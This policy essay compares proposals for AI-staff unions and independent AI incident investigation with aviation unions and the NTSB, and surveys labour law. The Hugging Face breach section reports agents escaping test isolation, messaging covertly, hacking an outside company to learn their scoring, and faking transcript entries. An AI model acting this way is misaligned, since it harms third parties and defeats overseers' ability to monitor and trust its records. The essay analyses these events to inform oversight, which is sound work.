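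AI companies already help to write the laws that govern them. Curi reports that they have come to see some regulation as inevitable and concentrate on shaping it in their favour. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Schweikert reports that lawmakers amended it to address concerns from Anthropic, a safety group and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. This may have been ordinary drafting, since protecting secrets is reasonable and the audit requirement survived. The $500 million revenue threshold also counts against the simplest account of regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to burden small ones.

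A union could make the problem worse if officials treated its support as independent confirmation. For example, the largest AI companies might ask for a ban on releasing powerful models that anyone can download, and a union of their staff might agree. The ban might prevent a terrible misuse, but it would also remove cheap competitors and raise the value of the staff's shares. The companies and the union would have different expertise but much the same financial interest. New York's DIGIT would be particularly dependent on outside advice because it announced its first full-time appointment only in September 2026.

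Officials could ask the union's representatives to disclose their shareholdings, and give more weight to the union's advice when it goes against its members' financial interests. ALPA's support for the fatigue rule partly meets this test, because the rule cost the airlines money, but pilots also got more rest from it. A request from AI staff for a mandatory delay before every release would deserve more weight, since the delay would probably reduce the value of their own shares.

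## Visible crashes, hidden failures and independent investigation

The fatigue rule that ALPA helped write followed a crash whose place, time and death toll nobody disputed. Crashes are easy to learn from partly because they are hard to hide. Journalists reach the site within hours, and the death toll is easy to establish. Airlines also report how many flights they make, so officials can calculate an accident rate and see whether it is falling. An airliner carries one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sounds, and both usually survive the impact.

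Investigators can use those recordings to work out what might have prevented the accident. After the collision near Washington, the NTSB simulated the flight with an alerting system that the airliner lacked. The crew would have heard warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. A union that wants such equipment in every cockpit can cite those numbers to Congress.

Many of the harms people fear from AI leave much less evidence than a plane crash does. If people slowly lose a skill because a model does the work for them, nobody can say exactly when the loss happened. If a model helps someone design a weapon, years may pass before anyone uses the weapon, and the only record of the model's help may be in the company's logs. When an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) misbehaves in a company's internal test, outsiders depend on the company to tell them. They rarely know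 how many times a company has run its agents, so they can't tell whether ten known failures came from a thousand runs or a billion.

### How the NTSB investigates a crash

Federal rules require an airline to notify the NTSB immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. The airline must then preserve the wreckage, the recorders and its own paperwork until the board takes custody. It may disturb the wreckage only to rescue people, prevent further damage or protect the public.

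One of the NTSB's own staff, the investigator-in-charge, leads the whole inquiry. Groups of specialists work under that person on subjects such as the engines, the weather and the crew's performance. A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen organisations, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. Many of them work for the airline, the manufacturer or the pilots' union, because the NTSB can't employ experts on every aircraft. The NTSB calls these organisations parties.

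Each group's chairman writes a factual report, and the parties check it before the NTSB adds it to a public file. The parties take no part in the analysis that follows, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*, but they may propose their own findings, which also become public. The staff's draft report reaches the board perhaps 12 to 18 months after the accident, according to an older NTSB page. The board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, then vote on the probable cause.

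The NTSB can recommend changes at any stage but can't order anyone to make them. Airways Magazine's *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work* explains that Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because regulators may themselves become part of an investigation. The FAA became part of the investigation into the collision near Washington. The NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that the NTSB blamed a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway, among other causes, and listed the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations as a contributing factor. An investigator inside the FAA might have found that criticism harder to write. But *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that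 a year and a half after the collision, the NTSB was still asking Congress to reconcile competing House and Senate bills.

The board looks for causes and doesn't decide who is legally to blame. Federal law keeps its final report out of damages suits. If the event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI leads the investigation, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

### What a union gains as a party, and what it gives up

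The rules on parties are in part 831 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Only organisations that can supply technical knowledge qualify. The NTSB has complete discretion over which ones it admits, and nobody can appeal its decisions.

A union that becomes a party to an investigation can put working pilots in the specialist groups, see the evidence as it comes in, correct the factual reports and propose its own probable cause. If the manufacturer says the crew misread an instrument, a pilot who flies the same aircraft can explain that the instrument is hard to read at night.

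In return, the union accepts several restrictions. Under the regulation, as published on FindLaw, nobody who holds a legal position or represents claimants or insurers may act for a party, and a party that breaks this rule can lose its status. Each representative signs an NTSB form certifying that they are taking part to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation. Parties also need the NTSB's permission to release information about the inquiry. In August 2014 the board removed both UPS and its pilots' union, the Independent Pilots Association, from an investigation into a cargo crash in Alabama because each had published its own analysis before the board met. A union that joins an investigation therefore gives up much of its freedom to criticise the employer publicly over that accident until the board has finished.

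The parties also have a lot at stake in the result. A manufacturer facing lawsuits would prefer the cause to be pilot error, and a pilots' union would prefer almost any other cause. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended strengthening the party process. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board*, RAND also found that conflicts of interest could in some cases threaten the integrity of an investigation. Including opposing parties provides some protection, because each has a reason to catch the other's errors. An AI investigation in which the company was the only party would lack that protection.

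### Protected reporting

Airliners now crash so rarely that the industry has to learn mostly from smaller events that staff report. The US has two main kinds of protected reporting.

NASA took on the Aviation Safety Reporting System after the 1974 TWA crash. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports, and NASA removes their names before sharing anything with the FAA. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the same violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, showed no lack of competence and had a clean record for the previous five years. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

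NASA can use a report to warn the whole industry, but it can't make an airline change anything. The Aviation Safety Action Programs at individual airlines are better placed to fix a problem. Reports go to a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA, and all three have to agree on what to do. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, drugs or alcohol, falsification or a deliberate disregard for safety. A pilot whose report it accepts may have to take extra training but normally faces no punishment from the airline or the FAA.

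A similar programme could help an AI engineer who set up a test environment badly and then noticed that an agent had reached the internet. She could report her mistake to a committee that included someone her colleagues had chosen, and the committee could check whether other teams had made the same one.

Removing an AI company employee's name from a safety report would protect her less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of airline flights take off every day, but perhaps only one team at one company is running a particular test, so the details would identify her. She may also be reporting what a model did rather than a mistake of her own, in which case a promise that her manager won't retaliate matters more to her than immunity from a regulator.

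### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

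METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, so an agent could pass them only by cheating. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them.

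The breach shows that AI failures aren't always invisible. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, but the cause took longer to find. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after a separate alert. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials (login details) its agents had obtained, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack.

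Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. Agents began leaving one another notes in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed both the notes and internet access that the company had not allowed. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were probing the internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and tightened the controls, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still had not understood that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

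The table compares what happened with what an official investigator might have done.

| Step | After the breach | With an investigator like the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | If the rules covered serious incidents, OpenAI might have had to report on 5 July, before the breach |
| Evidence | OpenAI saved files on 5 and 20 July, but also rebuilt systems to make them safe | Investigators could copy evidence before the rebuilding, where this was safe |
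| Investigator in charge | OpenAI, with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike | A government employee |
| Parties | METR and Redwood, by agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI, Hugging Face and a staff union could all contribute experts |
| Factual record | OpenAI's report, and a separate report that OpenAI could redact | A public file that all parties had checked |
| Probable cause | OpenAI's own explanation | A vote by board members |
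| Recommendations | OpenAI's plan for itself | Recommendations to any company or agency |

### Who controlled the investigation

METR and Redwood had far more access than outsiders usually get. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read the agents' messages and used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

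But OpenAI set the terms. It chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later attacks on its own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions and excluded the company's safeguards, its response and its plans for improvement. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators said that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals marked in the text.

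Another difficulty was that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Wijk and colleagues wrote that this had affected their judgement calls while drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't have this worry, because airlines have no choice but to cooperate.

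A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the narrow terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". Independence would not have solved every problem with the evidence. Agents had tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts in the dataset contained some faked actions. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. There was also too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

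A flight recorder is easier to trust because it has no stake in the investigation's outcome. An AI investigator would need logs that the agents can't alter, and people with enough time to check the analysis by hand.

### Where staff could have been a party

OpenAI attributes the breach to a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work. This technical explanation is fairly convincing, but OpenAI says much less about the people involved. On 27 June someone decided that the test could continue. An NTSB human performance group would want to know what that person could see, how many other alerts had come in that day, and who had the authority to stop the test. It would also ask what happened to the internal team's observations in May.

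Those questions are the strongest reason to give staff a place in the investigation. A union could have nominated engineers who run such tests or answer such alerts, and they would have known whether the written procedures matched what people did in practice, including overnight. METR and Redwood spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but mainly to understand the agents and the data. OpenAI was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and a union could have asked to join that review.

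A union could also have supported the people who made the decisions. The NTSB's rules let a witness bring a representative to an interview, and an engineer who gave bad advice in June might have spoken more freely with one present. Like ALPA after a crash, the union would have had reasons to shift attention from its members to their managers. Severe findings could also have lowered the value of its members' shares. Hugging Face, as another party, would have had good reason to challenge an account that spared everyone at OpenAI.

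### Delay between the event, its discovery and its disclosure

Outsiders can calculate the delays in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents nine days after the attack began and told the public the next day. That is quick for a computer intrusion, though by then the first signs inside the company were more than two months old.

Other cases are harder to judge. By late September OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The agency also runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A portal can keep working normally after an intrusion, so the people who depend on the agency might notice nothing. To judge how well OpenAI responded, the public needs to know when the agents got in, when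 the company found out and when it told the agency. An NTSB-style report would publish all three dates, but without one the public has to rely on OpenAI to say when it found out.

Anthropic has had similar failures. CFO Dive reported that Anthropic disclosed breaches by some of its models soon after OpenAI did. The disclosure came at the end of July, but the tests involved went back to April. Representative Lori Trahan said that we can't run AI safety "on the honor system."

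### Databases of AI incidents

Several organisations already collect reports of AI failures. The Federation of American Scientists describes databases run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The databases include cases where facial recognition led to the arrest of the wrong person and where trading algorithms disrupted markets. The Federation thinks their limited scope and reliability make them more suitable for holding companies to account in public than for government use.

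Both rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly contain failures that somebody outside the company has already noticed. METR keeps a more specialised catalogue of incidents involving agents. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it tried to hide. The ratings help readers compare cases, but a catalogue can't show whether agents are becoming safer unless companies also disclose how often they run them.

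Members of Congress have proposed official systems for reporting AI incidents and security flaws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Another bill would create a voluntary programme for companies to disclose security flaws in their models, according to *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross. Other companies could learn about a weakness from a database of flaws, but somebody would still have to investigate why a particular company had ignored it.

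### Proposals for an investigation board

The US has already tried something like the NTSB for computer security. President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity called for review boards modelled on it, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board had part-time members from government and industry and no power to demand evidence. In 2024 it published a harsh report on security failures at Microsoft. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A board created by Congress would have been harder to dismantle.

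In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a permanent one, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. The board could issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence or testify) and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near-misses, open to individuals as well as organisations, so an engineer could use it much as a pilot uses NASA's.

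Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced a rival bill on 18 November. Their board would sit inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would need a majority vote to start an investigation. It could not make rules, enforce them or assign legal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. A Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would instead create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the government's standards institute, NIST. Officials such as the Secretary of Commerce would choose its members.

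Markey's version looks most like the NTSB because its board would be independent and could compel evidence. But it might not have investigated the Hugging Face breach, because the bill focuses on federal systems and critical infrastructure, and a website for sharing AI models may not count as either. Both investigation boards would deal mainly with cyber incidents, so a case in which a model helped somebody make a biological weapon could fall outside their remit.

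METR has proposed investigations that focus on the AI system itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, independent researchers would examine what the agents did and whether they tried to deceive anyone, try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would work. METR and Redwood could not examine the link to training or the planned remedy at OpenAI in August.

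Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents they knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The threat of prison might make executives more careful, but it might also lead engineers to say nothing to safety investigators unless the law kept their statements out of court.

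Congress has more reason to act than it had in the summer. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats had signalled plans to investigate AI companies and push for new rules. A congressional inquiry can compel testimony, but politicians choose its subject, and it usually ends when they lose interest.

### What if the first great failure is the last?

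Aviation could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left everyone else able to fix the cause. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to investigate. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that AI oversight must therefore come before the disaster, and says that the United States built an independent nuclear regulator without waiting for a reactor to melt down. But that regulator didn't start work until 1975, after a reactor accident in Idaho killed three people in 1961 and another reactor partly melted near Detroit in 1966. The agency in charge at the time of both accidents also promoted nuclear power.

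The best reply to the objection is that investigators can learn from near-misses. If a model must get past three safeguards to cause a disaster, and each stops it nine times in ten, then in 1,000 attempts it will get past the first about 100 times and the second about ten times. The third will stop about nine of those ten. Investigators can then expect about nine very close calls for every disaster, and will probably see a close call before the first disaster.

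The reply is much weaker if the safeguards tend to fail together. If a model clever enough to get past the first safeguard gets past each of the others nine times in ten, then 1,000 attempts produce 81 disasters, and the last safeguard stops only nine attempts. A disaster would probably happen before any serious warning. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from what happened in July and now wants its security controls to be independent of one another. A model could also remove the warnings by hiding its failures, which is a realistic worry because the agents tried to edit their own transcripts.

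One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. That may be too pessimistic, since agents that are bad at hiding will probably give more warnings. But OpenAI had several warnings before July and did not prevent the breach.

Near-misses also have to lead to changes quickly. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. After agreeing their terms, METR and Redwood took four weeks to publish a report on a few narrow questions, and the NTSB often takes more than a year. An investigator of AI incidents would need to issue urgent recommendations within days, as the NTSB can, and leave the full explanation for later.

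## What the law lets AI staff bargain over, refuse and disclose

Suppose one of OpenAI's on-call staff had wanted to stop the test after the 27 June alert, and a manager had overruled her. Employment law would largely have determined whether she could refuse to work on the test, warn someone outside the company, or join her colleagues in demanding a rule for next time.

US airline pilots come under the Railway Labor Act, which Congress extended to airlines in 1936. AI company staff come under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935, which covers most private employers.

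### What a US company has to bargain over

If most of a group of employees choose a union, the NLRA requires the company to bargain with it in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. The company doesn't have to agree to anything, but it generally can't change its practice on a mandatory subject until the two sides have bargained to a deadlock.

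Bargaining over other subjects is optional under the Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958). Borg-Warner, a manufacturer, refused to sign any contract that didn't require employees to vote on its last offer before striking. The Court held that the company could propose this clause but not insist on it, because it concerned the union's dealings with its own members. The same limit applies to unions, so a union of AI staff could ask for an outside audit but could not legally refuse to sign a contract without one.

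*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) is a bigger obstacle. A cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home in a dispute over its fee, and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of ending the contract, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. It also gave "product type and design" as an example of a decision too remote from employment to require bargaining. An AI company would argue that choosing when to release a model is such a decision, and it would probably win.

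The union could word its demand as a limit on workload rather than on the product, because workload is much closer to a mandatory subject of bargaining. For example, instead of forbidding the company to release a model until evaluators have had six weeks with it, a clause could say that no evaluator has to complete an assessment in less than six weeks. The company could escape that clause by releasing the model without an assessment. But if its published safety framework promised one, the state laws that bind large developers to their frameworks would require the assessment, and the contract would give evaluators at least six weeks to complete it.

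The table applies these cases to five demands. Its entries are predictions, because the Court was thinking about factories and cleaners.

| Demand | What the company probably has to bargain over | What it can probably refuse to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | A rule that it needs good cause to dismiss or discipline anyone, enforced by an arbitrator | Protection for outsiders who are not its employees |
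| Safety-team staffing | Workload, overtime and deadlines | How much money or computing power goes to safety research |
| Outside audit | Whether it can punish staff for what they tell the auditor | Whether to have an audit, and who does it |
| Delayed release | Overtime before a launch | The release date |
| Halt to automated AI research | Severance and retraining, and possibly the decision to replace staff | Whether to build AI systems that can do research |

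The "possibly" in the last row comes from *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964). Fibreboard replaced its maintenance staff with contractors who did the same work in the same plant, and the Supreme Court held that it should have bargained over that decision. A union could argue that an AI system that takes over a researcher's job is like those contractors. The company would reply that the system is its product, and that no union can require it to bargain over what it builds. Both arguments are reasonable because an AI system can be both the company's product and the researcher's replacement.

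Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more optimistic. He argues that many safety issues, including whistleblower protection, audits and safety-team staffing, are also workplace issues. He would start with automated research, which threatens the researchers' own jobs. He seems right about whistleblowing and partly right about staffing, but the case for audits is weak.

A company may still agree to an optional clause, and Alexander gives a reason it might want to. AI companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside them can enforce those promises, which a union could do.

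### Researchers who count as managers

The NLRA doesn't protect supervisors. Anyone with the authority to use independent judgement in hiring, disciplining, promoting or assigning other employees is a supervisor, even if they spend little of their working week doing so. A lead researcher who suggests experiments to colleagues may be protected, but one who effectively decides their promotions is not. A company could therefore dispute whether the law protects many of its most senior people, who are also the hardest to replace.

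The law also excludes people who make company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held that professors at a private university were managers because together they set its curriculum, grading and admissions standards. If a union of AI staff won its members a real say over which models the company releases, the company could argue that those members had become managers and lost their right to a union.

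Pilots avoid this problem because the Railway Labor Act covers "subordinate officials" as well as ordinary employees. A captain can therefore command a crew, refuse a flight and still belong to ALPA.

### Acting together without a union

Alexander doubts that AI staff need a recognised union, because the NLRA also protects employees who act together without one. He says two employees standing behind a sign that reads "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough.

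The leading case, *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), supports him on that point. On a bitterly cold day in January 1959, the furnace failed at a Baltimore machine shop and seven workers walked out. They had no union and had made no formal demand. The company fired them, and the Supreme Court held that the firings were illegal.

But those men were protesting their own working conditions. Engineers who walk out because a model might help someone attack a hospital are acting mostly for other people's safety, so the law may not protect them. Alexander considers the argument that a disaster that killed everyone would also harm working conditions at AI companies. He thinks it would probably fail, because the disaster would have to harm those conditions more than it harmed everything else.

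Employees also generally have to stop work altogether to be protected by the Act. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces it, has long held that people who stay at work on full pay can't choose which of their duties to perform. A company could therefore probably fire an engineer who keeps improving a model's mathematical ability but refuses to help automate research.

A union contract can protect an employee who is the only one to refuse a task. James Brown, a truck driver in Detroit, refused to drive a truck because he thought its brakes were faulty. His union's contract let drivers refuse unsafe vehicles, although he didn't mention it at the time. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the Supreme Court held that one employee who reasonably and honestly invokes a right in a union contract is acting together with the colleagues who won it. A contract that let AI staff refuse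 specified kinds of work could therefore protect a researcher who refused alone.

Criticising the product in public is riskier. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that called its programmes second-rate but didn't mention the dispute. The station fired them, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals in *Jefferson Standard* (1953). Staff can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by linking their criticism to their working conditions. Employees of a Minneapolis sandwich chain put up posters suggesting that customers might get sandwiches made by sick workers, because the staff had no paid sick leave. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), a federal appeals court found the posters so disloyal that the owner could fire those responsible. AI staff who publicly called their company's model dangerous would be making a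 much more damaging claim about the product.

People can lose their jobs even if their strike is lawful. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), a company has been able to hire permanent replacements for employees who strike over pay or conditions. The strikers then have a right only to later vacancies, unless they were striking against unlawful conduct by the employer. A researcher on a work visa who loses the job may also have to leave the country.

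Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act (1947) gives stronger protection to employees who stop work because of "abnormally dangerous" conditions, since it doesn't treat their stoppage as a strike. It would have suited pilots well, but they come under different laws. For section 502 to apply, the danger has to be where the employees work, and the Supreme Court has required objective evidence of it. An AI researcher in a safe office could hardly ever use it, however dangerous the model.

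### Does scarcity matter more than the law?

Alexander responds to most of these limits by arguing that the best AI researchers barely need legal protection. If a dozen of them threaten to leave, he argues, the company will want to negotiate even if the law doesn't require it, and firing them would make national news. Lawyers tend to worry about warehouse or coffee-shop workers, whom an employer can replace within days.

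Sceptics reply that researchers also have a lot to lose. Their unvested shares may be worth millions, and some need the company to sponsor their visas. Sceptics add that many of the most valuable researchers are probably supervisors. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, disagreed with much of one such assessment and moved its writer towards thinking a union was possible.

Scarce skills protect a large group of staff better than a small one. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggests that a company will sometimes dismiss a few people even when it could not easily lose dozens. Campaigns usually start with a few people, so they most need legal protection. That protection is weak because the Board can't fine a company for an unlawful dismissal. It can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay her lost wages, minus whatever she has earned elsewhere. A researcher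 who found an equally well-paid job within two weeks would be owed very little.

### An agreement between staff at two companies

Alexander proposes that staff at two rival companies agree to refuse the same work. In his example, OpenAI tells its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a design whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor. When they object, Sam Altman says that Anthropic will build one first. The researchers then ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If they would, neither company has to fear that the other will build one first.

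If the two chief executives made this bargain themselves, they would risk prosecution under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Unions have an exemption because otherwise any strike for higher wages might count as illegal price-fixing. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court explained that a union keeps the exemption as long as it pursues its members' own interests and does not combine with "non-labor groups", which include employers.

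*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) shows how a union can lose its antitrust exemption. A small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large mine owners had agreed to impose the same high wages on every mine, knowing that small mines could not afford them. The Court held that the union could demand the same wage from every employer if that was its own policy, but would lose the exemption if it had promised one group of employers that it would impose that wage on their competitors.

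In Alexander's example, whether the exemption applies depends mainly on who made the agreement. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who talk only to one another, and who each decide what to demand from their own employer, have the best claim to it. If Altman asks his staff to arrange a matching refusal at Anthropic, or signs a contract in which the union promises to bind Anthropic too, the bargain looks like the one alleged in *Pennington*. The advantage Alexander claims for such a deal is that it gives executives an option they don't have themselves, but the more they take part in it, the less likely it is to be legal.

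What the researchers demand also matters. Refusing to automate their own jobs is plainly in their interest as employees, but refusing a design because people can't monitor it is a judgement about the product. A court might decide that no exemption covers that second kind of refusal, even if the executives had no part in it.

Even if the agreement lost the exemption, a challenger would still have to prove it illegal by showing that it harmed competition. But the staff might not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because it thought Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

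Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal. He would welcome it anyway, because human-level AI might arrive before a court case ended, and he expects any sanctions to be weak. That seems too relaxed, since companies that prove an antitrust injury can recover three times their losses, and the losses from delaying a leading model could be very large. An employee thinking of organising such a refusal should speak to an antitrust lawyer before calling anyone at the other company.

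The agreement also wouldn't bind other companies. Alexander notes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer, though he hopes two unions might set a standard that governments later adopt. A union that lobbies for such a standard is on safer legal ground, because *Pennington* also confirmed that antitrust law generally doesn't restrict attempts to persuade the government, even by competitors acting together.

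### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London, who come under British law, are seeking the first recognised union at a frontier AI company. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises a November 2026 WIRED article that reported this history.

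In the spring of 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work, and more than 600 employees opposed the deal. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the DeepMind campaigners want Google to stop Israel and the US military from using its AI, restore the old pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Some DeepMind staff around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve core products such as the Gemini assistant.

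The vote at DeepMind in early May involved fewer staff than many headlines implied. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, but Fortune (2026) reported that staff in general had not voted. People who join a union nearly always want it recognised, so the result is weak evidence of what their colleagues want.

The CWU and another union, Unite, then asked Google to recognise them jointly. Google refused on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-funded conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the offer opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, the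 public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

They did so on 12 November, after several meetings that left staff feeling ignored. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had handed the matter to human resources as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who didn't.

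In their application, the unions ask the committee to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. WIRED, which saw the application, reported that it covers about 1,000 people in product-focused roles and that staff expected a ballot in the coming months. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that staff would vote "soon" and put their number at 1,200, the same figure she gave for the whole London office. Neither WIRED nor Steinhorn reported that the committee had ordered a ballot. WIRED's figure is probably the better estimate of the group the unions want to represent, though the committee can change who belongs to it.

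The unions would win if more people voted yes than no. Until the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the rules, the yes votes also had to make up at least 40 per cent of everyone in the group. If 1,000 people were eligible and half voted, 251 yes votes would now be enough, compared with 400 before. The organisers hope that more than half will vote. A union that won with 251 votes would find it hard to threaten a strike.

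Staff could also lose a vote on union recognition. On 26 November, UK staff at the video game company Rockstar Games rejected a union by 75.3 per cent to 24.7, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar had fired 31 of the union's members a year earlier, and a tribunal had yet to rule on claims that it fired them for union activity. Some staff may have voted no out of fear, and others because they liked the company as it was.

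Elsewhere in the UK, Google has agreed to let a different union, Prospect, meet employees in its offices and tell them about the benefits of joining (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement does not give Prospect the right to bargain for its members. It covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it had signed to comply with a new law that gives unions access to workplaces.

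### Pay, hours and holidays

The staff organised over military contracts, but their unions asked Google to bargain over "pay, hours and holidays". LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be outside the scope of bargaining. According to Steinhorn, by December DeepMind was arguing that staff could not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

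DeepMind is right that, if the committee orders recognition, the law can force it to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. It would bargain over other subjects only if it agreed to. That is why the unions used this phrase in their request, as they had in an earlier campaign (Unite the Union, *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*). The committee published an outcome on a joint application about Google UK in November 2025 (Central Arbitration Committee, *CAC Outcome*, 2025), but the company still had no recognised union there in May 2026.

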